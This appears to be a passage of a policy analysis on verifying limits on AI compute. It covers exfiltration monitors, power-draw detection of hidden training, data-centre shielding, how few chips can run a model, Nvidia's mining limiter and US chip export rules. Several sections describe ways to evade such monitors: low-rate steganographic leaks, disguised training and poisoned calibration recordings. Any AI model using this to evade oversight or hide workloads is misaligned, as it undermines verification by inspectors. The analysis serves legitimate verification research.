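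Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, staged attacks. They first measured how often tokens mismatched in honest answers from four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens did, but 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would often go off on honest answers.

Their monitor instead accumulates evidence over many answers. In simplified form, the evidence score starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains an unusually suspicious mismatch, and by a number slightly below 1 if it doesn't. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and software stay like those used to calibrate it.

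The monitor caught every attack by a hacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues' detector caught none of the same attacks and flagged every honest stream of answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues counted the first token the detector labelled dangerous as an alarm, while Rinberg and colleagues had let users decide when to act.

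A hacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, and mismatches also occur there without an attack. The table shows the share of these attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected within 250 answers, with hidden bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
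| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

A state that breaks an agreement in its own data centre would probably know the seed, so these are the more relevant results. At 0.03 bits per token, a server writing 1,000 tokens a second would need over 8,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model, but it could leak a 200-word message (about 10,000 bits) in under six minutes. The message would need several times as many tokens as each test stream contained, so the monitor might still catch it. Recomputation protects large files much better than short secrets, which may include the result of a forbidden computation.

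Both studies also assume that the log is complete, the checking server can be trusted and data has no other way out. A company defending itself against a hacker can arrange much of this, but an inspector in a rival state's data centre would have to secure all of it against its owners.

### Measuring a chip's electricity use

A chip's power draw could reveal work that isn't logged. Training has a recognisable pattern because the chip processes the text, does about twice as much computation to work out how to adjust the weights, and then updates them.

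In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to detect training. These sensors report figures such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

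They then acted as both evader and detector over five rounds. In each round they disguised training in new ways, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and then retrained the classifier on those disguises. In the last round the evader could study the previous classifier, and some disguises escaped it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on the other disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the work disguised in ways it hadn't seen. When training was spread over several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6 per cent.

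These results depend on accurate readings, and an owner who controls the software can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need protected sensors, signed readings and secure monitoring software, which a design like FlexHEG could provide.

The alternative is to measure the current from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

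They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training with three of the four disguises, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught 48 to 88 per cent with the fourth, which made small changes to a model between stretches of inference. Adding a check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

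Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave his detector no examples of training. He recorded the chip doing its declared work, which was idling and running one small model, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he inserted between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would have over 1,000 false alarms an hour.

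The detector depends on accurate recordings of honest work. Kimpson found that an operator could make it miss one form of hidden training by secretly training for 90 seconds during a 30-minute recording. The detector then raised no alarms on honest work and still recognised undisguised training, so the inspector would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. He did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise in response to the detector.

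All three studies test whether a chip is training a model. A ban on running a particular model is harder to check, because approved and banned models both perform inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues that distinguished between families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But WAVE relied on a diagnostic tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which makes it impractical for continuous monitoring.

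Kimpson's results are slightly more encouraging. When he left out the recordings of the model reading prompts, the detector flagged every instance of prompt-reading, although this was ordinary inference by the same model. A detector like this might therefore notice a banned model too. But it might miss one that differs from the approved model only in its weights, since the chip would do the same multiplications in the same order. Nobody seems to have tested this.

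There is less evidence from larger sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter outside a whole data centre, but all its power readings are simulated. Few experiments have classified a data centre's network traffic either. Rahman and Tajdari think data moving between chips helped their classifier recognise training on several GPUs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server could be used to tell training from inference, since both split work among neighbouring chips. They also expect little from counting the chips used for each job, because a state that controls the whole data centre could divide a large job into small, innocent-looking ones.

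### Monitoring the building instead of the chip

A verifier would need much less of this if it could trust signed reports from the chips. But independent researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated the protections for secret data and signed reports in current commercial processors. A verifier therefore can't assume those protections would hold against a state that owns the hardware.

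Naci Cankaya and MIRI's technical governance team have worked on a way around this without having to trust the chips. Monitoring equipment added to existing data centres would record all the data that passes between the chips and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the data centre's outside connection that would copy, hash and timestamp all the traffic. When the verifier asked about a particular period, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic.

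Recording all the traffic would help catch a banned model running in a chip's spare time, which recomputation alone can miss. Such a model needs to receive requests and send its answers to somebody. If rerunning the declared work reproduces all the recorded traffic, any answers from a banned model must have left by another route.

Hidden equipment could send data out by many other routes, including radio, power cables, and vibrations in pipes and metal racks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment that sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only ordinary memory chips. Blocking every signal would be very expensive, so the proposal allows a leak of a few thousand bits a second.

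Copying a large model at that speed would be impractical. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits a second, moving it would take about three and a half years. Hidden links this slow would also be useless for the usual way of training one model across many groups of chips, because the groups constantly exchange large amounts of data.

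Links limited to five kilobits a second would be less of an obstacle to using a model that is already inside a pod. They could carry about 600 characters of plain text a second, faster than anyone can read. MIRI proposes monitoring each pod, a group of perhaps eight racks, as a unit, and considers a pod about the largest unit that inference needs. Chips inside a pod could exchange data freely, so one pod with a hidden copy of a banned model could run it and send out the answers as text over the slow link. But MIRI calls such links "borderline useless" for hidden inference spread over several pods, especially if the verifier also wipes the chips' memory at intervals. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared hard drives, from which an operator could reload the model after each wipe.

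To keep leaks this small, the verifier would put a metal enclosure around each pod, fill it with radio noise and listen for signals that shouldn't be there. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the limit:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the channel's maximum capacity in bits per second, *B* is its bandwidth, and *S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier must keep the signal below about 1/1,400,000 of the noise. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. Power cables and cooling pipes would need separate filters and electrical grounding.

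MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers they monitor. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, not from a trial. The author is also unsure whether inspectors would have the advantage over a state that had hidden equipment deep inside the machines, even if they took samples apart.

Some parts of the approach already exist. Karvonen and colleagues have published working software for recomputation and used it to check several companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Manufacturers sell shielded enclosures and power filters. Engineers have also shown that ordinary radios can largely cancel a jamming signal they know in advance, which would let the verifier jam and listen at the same time. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* is still a schematic design. There seems to be no published trial of the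 whole system in a working data centre.

### Chips that nobody can inspect

All of these methods require access to the chip or to its work. Recomputation requires a log from the data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp had to clamp a probe around a cable, and Kimpson needed recordings of the same chip doing legitimate work. MIRI's design relies on guards, cameras and surprise inspections. Better detection rates would make it harder to misuse a chip in a declared data centre, but they would not help a verifier find 16 H100s in an undeclared building.

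## Calculations of how few chips a model needs

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, or weights. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. At the training speed they assume, 16 H100s would need about six years to train it. But nine H100s have enough memory to hold the weights, and with a little more for working memory, they could start running the model the same day.

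A developer has to finish training a model before it is useful, so a limit on hardware can delay the model for years. Inference can be done one token at a time, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, that is at most 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per token, less than a trillionth of the compute used in training. Whether someone can run the model depends mainly on whether their chips can hold the weights and how quickly the chips can read them.

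### How much memory a model takes

The memory a model needs is

*M* = *P* × *b* + *W*

where *M* is the memory in gigabytes, *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *b* is the number of bytes used to store each parameter, and *W* is the working memory in gigabytes. A byte is eight bits. Models often start with 16 bits per parameter, and operators round them to eight or four, usually at some cost in quality.

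The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter or 500 GB at 4 bits. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the weights need 13 chips at 8 bits or seven at 4 bits, not counting working memory. The table shows how many H100s are needed to hold the weights of models of several sizes.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 11 | 6 | 3 |
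| 671 billion | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | 13 | 7 |

Most of the working memory is the KV cache, which stores the model's calculations about all previous tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache grows with the length and number of conversations.

These figures are slightly too low in practice. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) reports the memory used by Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, on a server with eight GPUs. At 8 bits per parameter, the formula gives 405 GB for the weights, but the model took up about 487 GB, 20 per cent more, partly because some parameters stayed at 16 bits. The server had about 114 GB left for the cache, enough for six conversations of around 24,000 words each.

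With the same 20 per cent added, a trillion-parameter model would need 1,200 GB at 8 bits, which is a tight fit on 16 H100s. At 4 bits it would need 600 GB and would fit on a single server with eight H100s.

The amount of cache a conversation needs depends on the model's design as well as its size. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated the hardware limits on running several large models. Their figures imply that a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 32 GB of cache with Llama 3.1 405B but only about 4 GB with DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model.

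### How fast one copy can run

To write a token, a chip has to read from memory all the weights that the token requires. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets an upper limit on speed:

*R* = *B* / *D*

Here *R* is the number of tokens per second in one conversation, *B* is the memory bandwidth (how many gigabytes the chips can read per second), and *D* is the number of gigabytes they read for each token.

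An H100 reads 3,350 GB a second from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 35 GB, and the chip has to read all of it to write each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates that one H100 can write at most 96 tokens a second with such a model. When several chips share a model, their reading speeds add up, so thirteen H100s running the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits could write at most 44 tokens a second, or about 2,000 words a minute.

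This calculation assumes that the model uses all of its weights for every token. Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. The chips still have to hold all the weights, since the next token may need different ones, but they read far fewer per token. If the trillion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its limit on 13 H100s would rise from 44 tokens a second to about 1,100.

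Real speeds are lower, partly because the chips also have to read the cache. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that in one 8-billion-parameter model, the cache's share of everything read grew from 0.5 per cent at 512 tokens to 24 per cent at about 32,000. Software also rarely uses all of the bandwidth. In *LazyWeights* (2026), it used 40 to 64 per cent in tests on a small Nvidia computer. Chips that share a model must also keep exchanging partial results.

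An operator can get much more output from the same chips by serving many conversations at once, because the chips can read each weight once and use it for every conversation. Davies and colleagues modelled eight chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs running Llama 3.1 405B. A single user would get 86 tokens a second. With as many users as the memory allowed, each would get 43, for a total of about 17,000 tokens a second. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume nearly perfect software. Even so, a cluster that can run one copy of a model can often handle hundreds of short conversations at once.

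### A threshold chosen for training

Scher and colleagues chose their draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents largely because of how long training would take. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and they assume that training uses half of that. Sixteen of them would then take:

- 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty would start to monitor training;
- two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where it would ban training.

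They also wanted a limit high enough that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident and inspectors would have some chance of enforcing it.

The treaty deliberately does not restrict inference. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to these models, but not from using them. They accept that controlling inference as well would require more invasive measures.

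The monitoring threshold would be far too high to restrict inference. The eight chips in Davies and colleagues' calculation count as about nine H100-equivalents, so nobody would monitor them, but at 17,000 tokens a second they could generate roughly a billion words a day.

The first version of the treaty counted only the chips' speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a later version also limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI added this limit to stop people from training a model on many small clusters linked over the internet, but it also affects inference. Nvidia's H200 is no faster than an H100 at arithmetic but holds 141 GB. The original rule would have allowed 16 H200s, with a total of 2,256 GB, while the new one allows nine, which is still enough to hold a trillion-parameter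 model.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s could still hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. To prevent that, the authority would have to monitor every cluster of seven or more chips. Even then, a 70-billion-parameter model would fit on one chip.

The treaty would, however, make hidden inference less efficient. If someone splits their chips into small, separate clusters, each cluster has to store its own copy of the weights. *Decode Token Parallelism* reports that eight servers sharing one copy of Llama 3.1 405B have about five times as much room for conversations as eight servers with a copy each. Small clusters also generate text more slowly. Davies and colleagues calculate that a single user of that model gets 86 tokens a second from eight chips, 290 from 32 and 776 from 128.

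These penalties are much smaller than those for training, which depends on fast connections between clusters that the treaty also restricts. Copies of a finished model can work on separate tasks and exchange only text. The treaty would count chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, but an inspector would have trouble detecting a link that carried only a few pages of text an hour.

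### Running a model at all and running it efficiently

Scher and Thiergart thought that control might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needed more than 64 cutting-edge chips. Sixty-four H100s have 5,120 GB of memory, enough for the weights of a model with five trillion parameters at 8 bits or ten trillion at 4. Newer chips have more. Barnett estimates that the top open models need around one terabyte, or 13 H100s, so on memory alone they are well below the 64-chip level.

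The speed formula can test their other suggestion, that consumer machines may be too slow to undermine limits on data-centre chips. When a model doesn't fit in memory, the machine has to read the missing weights from its drive for each token, and *LazyWeights* adds this time to the time spent reading from memory.

The table gives the shortest possible time that a data-centre server and two cheaper machines would each take to write 100,000 tokens, about as much as a model might write while working through a hard problem. It covers two models, both at 4 bits. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, while the mixture of experts uses 40 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. I assumed typical speeds for the cheaper machines.

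| Machine | Reads per second | Llama 3.1 405B | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 26,800 GB | 13 minutes | 75 seconds |
| Workstation with 600 GB of ordinary memory | 100 GB | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| PC reading the weights from its drive | 7 GB | 33 days | 3.3 days |

All of these times are optimistic, especially the 75 seconds, since the server's chips also need time to communicate. But the comparison mostly supports Scher and Thiergart for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, because few people would wait a month for an answer that a server could write in minutes.

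The mixture-of-experts model is harder to restrict this way. The workstation would generate up to five tokens a second, or about 225 words a minute, which is roughly as fast as people read. That would be too slow for a company with many customers but fast enough for one patient person who wanted instructions for something dangerous. The treaty's memory limit might not cover the workstation either, because it uses ordinary computer memory rather than accelerator memory.

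Efficiency can mean a low cost per token or a fast single conversation, and *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the two. An operator can lower the cost by serving many users together, but each of them waits longer. A business has to care about cost, while a state that needs a few answers for a weapons programme can pay 100 times the normal price per token. Chip controls that make inference expensive would therefore deter the business much more than the state.

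### What fits on a gaming card

When a model is small enough for a consumer graphics card, the efficiency gap nearly disappears. These cards typically read memory at around 1,000 GB a second, about a third of the H100's speed. MIRI puts the H100's computing capacity at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. A ban on data-centre chips would have little effect on a user running such a model on their own card.

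In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models that fit on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Epoch found that the card could run models that matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier.

In Epoch's data, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024, when it was one of the best models in the world. EXAONE's 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 4 bits, which leaves half of the card's memory for the cache.

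Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For example, its data includes Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a model small enough for a phone, released in August 2025. It scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, was much lower than Claude's, at 52 per cent against 77.

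Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged closed ones by five to 22 months, and in May 2026 it put the gap at about four months. So if a closed model became dangerous, an open-weight model with similar abilities might follow within months and run on one or two servers. A version for gaming cards might come some months later.

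Such forecasts assume that developers remain free to train new models. Somebody has to train each smaller model, often on a large model's answers. A treaty that limited training could therefore lengthen the lag or stop small models from catching up, even if nobody could restrict the small models that already existed.

There is some disagreement about how far this trend can go. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says that phones in 2026 can run models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and that the largest models will stay in data centres "for the foreseeable future". That may well be true, since developers will keep using all the hardware they can get for their best models. But the amount of hardware needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so the prediction gives much less reassurance that models at that level will stay in data centres.

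### How quickly the requirement falls

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues conclude from this that the cluster size above which an authority must monitor would have to fall just as fast. A threshold of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. By MIRI's comparison, it would reach an ordinary consumer PC after about three and a half to four and a half years.

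Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Together, the two trends would let someone with a fixed budget do almost four times as much each year as the year before. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

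These estimates are all for training, and the hardware needed for inference may fall at a different rate. The number of parameters matters more for inference, and a developer can often make a smaller model as good as a larger one by training it for longer or on the larger model's outputs. This takes extra computation once, but everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less memory.

Epoch's data suggest that the number of chips needed for a given level of capability can fall very quickly. The data list the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has not confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If that figure for GPT-4 is right, it had 67 times as many parameters as Gemma 2. At 4 bits per parameter,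 GPT-4's weights would need 12 H100s, while Gemma 2's would fit on a gaming card.

A factor of 67 is a poor guide to a typical year. It comes from comparing just two models, and OpenAI may have made GPT-4 much larger than it needed to be. Gemma may also be worse in ways that neither score measures. But even a factor of three a year would soon make a fixed threshold obsolete. To prevent this, the draft treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think the chip limits would last without it.

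### When a task needs more chips

But models also need more memory per request as they write long chains of reasoning before answering, which improves their results on hard problems. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), this is pushing the text a model handles per request from about 1,000 tokens towards 100,000 or even a million. With Llama 3.1 405B, a million tokens would need about 240 GB of cache at 8 bits, as much memory as three more H100s. A model with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's would need about 33 GB.

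Slow machines are less practical for long reasoning. The workstation in the table could run the mixture-of-experts model and write a short answer in a couple of minutes, but it would need at least two days to write a million tokens. An attacker who had to try hundreds of approaches to a problem would want a server, and probably several.

The number of chips needed also depends on how many copies of the model run at once. Suppose a research project ran 10,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B simultaneously, each with 128,000 tokens of working notes. Davies and colleagues calculate that eight chips can support about 12 such copies, so the project would need around 6,600 chips in groups of eight. It would need around 3,400 in groups of 128, which use less memory on duplicate weights. Both totals are far above Scher and Thiergart's level of 64.

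An authority could stop a project on that scale without finding every chip, as long as it missed no more than a few hundred. But if one copy of a model could design a weapon in a week, a single server would be enough to do it, or a single gaming card for some models.

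## Past attempts to limit what chips can be used for

No authority has stopped chips from running a particular AI model, but there are two partial precedents. In 2021 Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards without slowing other tasks. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of AI chips, which has forced it to define what an AI chip is.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021 people were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers struggled to find any. Miners guessed answers to a mathematical puzzle to win new coins. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

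In February 2021, Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. In May, Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that the company was extending the limit to three more models, halving their hash rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is Halving the Ethereum Hash Rate* noted that the change applied only to newly made cards, so cards that people already owned kept their full speed. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to separate gamers from miners, because it sold miners a different product. According to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021), sales aimed at mining brought in $150 million in the first quarter.

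The first version of the limit lasted only a few weeks before Nvidia accidentally published a driver, the software that operates the card, without it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA announces GeForce RTX 30 LHR series GPUs* calls the May announcement a reintroduction. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May needed a driver with an updated limit, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

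The second version of the limit worked better. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, but in late 2021 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, ruled out a full unlock, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. By May 2022 mining software could restore full mining speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

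A block-list for AI models would work much like Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards. The card had to recognise mining, because slowing its memory would have slowed games too. Owners had the cards at home and made money by getting round the limit. Once somebody had written software to do that, other owners only had to download it.

Mining was probably easier to recognise than a banned model would be. Every Ethereum miner had to do the same calculation, because the network rejected answers from any other, whereas someone with a banned model can change its weights slightly and still get useful answers. Nvidia also had a much easier goal, since it only needed to make its gaming cards a poor investment for most miners. It was content to halve the cards' mining speed, but a dangerous model is still dangerous when it runs at half speed.

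However, the limit was fairly light security on a consumer product. Nvidia had no inspectors, and the cards had no sealed enclosures or self-destructing keys. The case is good evidence against relying on a software limit in chips that their owners control. It is weak evidence about whether a hardened design such as FlexHEG would survive attack, or whether owners would still risk removing a limit if doing so broke an international agreement.

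### How the United States defines an AI chip

Export controls restrict chips according to what they could do, which avoids the problem of recognising a forbidden task. Scher and Thiergart cite them as an existing example of how a regime could decide which chips to monitor and which to ignore.

The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

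TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels this out, so 600 trillion eight-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The Bureau also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

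The definition has two tiers for chips meant for data centres:

- The upper tier covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H100 is well within the upper tier. Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise cut a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the upper tier.

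The rules are more lenient for gaming cards. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the card in Epoch's comparison, has a TPP of about 6,700. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,750 but the same 32 GB of memory and memory bandwidth, so it could hold the same models and generate a single answer about as fast.

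### Chips designed to fall below the line

The first version of the definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that reached 4,800 on the same scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. It had no density test. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which kept the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 GB a second. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

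A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition. It dropped the link-speed test and introduced performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The rule also created a "gray zone" of chips that passed the new tests but went against the rule's purpose, and required companies to notify the government before exporting them. These changes brought the A800 and H800 under export control.

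Nvidia then designed the H20, which went on sale in 2024. The table compares it with the H100 and the H200. The last two rows use the formulas for memory and speed from the previous section and leave out working memory and other overheads.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
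| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 3,350 GB | 4,000 GB | 4,800 GB |
| Chips needed to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Most tokens per second from one chip (70 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 96 | 114 | 137 |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2 for slower chips. It has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, which makes it poor for training. But it holds more weights than an H100 and reads them faster, so it can generate a single answer faster.

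The H20 falls behind the H100 when it serves many users at once. At eight bits per parameter, a chip reads one byte for each weight and uses it for two operations per conversation. An H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, enough for 37 conversations, and adding more slows everyone down. An H100 can do 591, enough for 295. The H20 is also slower at reading prompts, because a chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes many operations for each byte read. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take an H20 at least 4.7 seconds and an H100 at least 0.7.

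A company with millions of customers would care a lot about this. A small group using a banned model in secret would hardly notice.

The H20 also exposes a weakness in counting chips by computing speed. By that measure, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would let someone keep 106 unmonitored H20s. Together they would have more than 10,000 GB of memory, enough to hold a model with ten trillion parameters at 8 bits each. MIRI's later limit on memory would reduce the number of H20s to 13, which could still hold a trillion-parameter model.

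### Adding memory to the rules

Chinese companies showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips at first, but in early 2025 they reportedly ordered more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors. Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308 and that Nvidia expected it to cost the company $5.5 billion. The official reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer.

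The government changed its mind within months. In July it signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed.

The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January 2026. The Bureau now considers applications to export chips from the United States to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. It normally refused such applications before. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, are both within the limits.

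Before chips can be exported, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' computing speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. A treaty could use the same method, since all four are much easier to measure than what a chip is running. The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use and list certain foreign customers who will use them remotely. These conditions restrict use, but they rely on paperwork and promises, and nothing in the chip enforces them.

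The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also uses TPP. It requires a licence once Chinese-headquartered companies get access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In groups of eight, those H100s could run 93 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The same allowance would cover about 5,000 H20s, which together have eight times as much memory.

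This rule exempts one use from licensing: computing that exclusively runs commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to customers. To qualify, companies must submit an online report, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau would face the usual difficulty in checking such a report, because recommending videos and running a language model can both be inference on the same chips.

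Even a clear definition does not determine how many chips reach a country. Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China has also restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

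### Would a treaty's definition hold up better?

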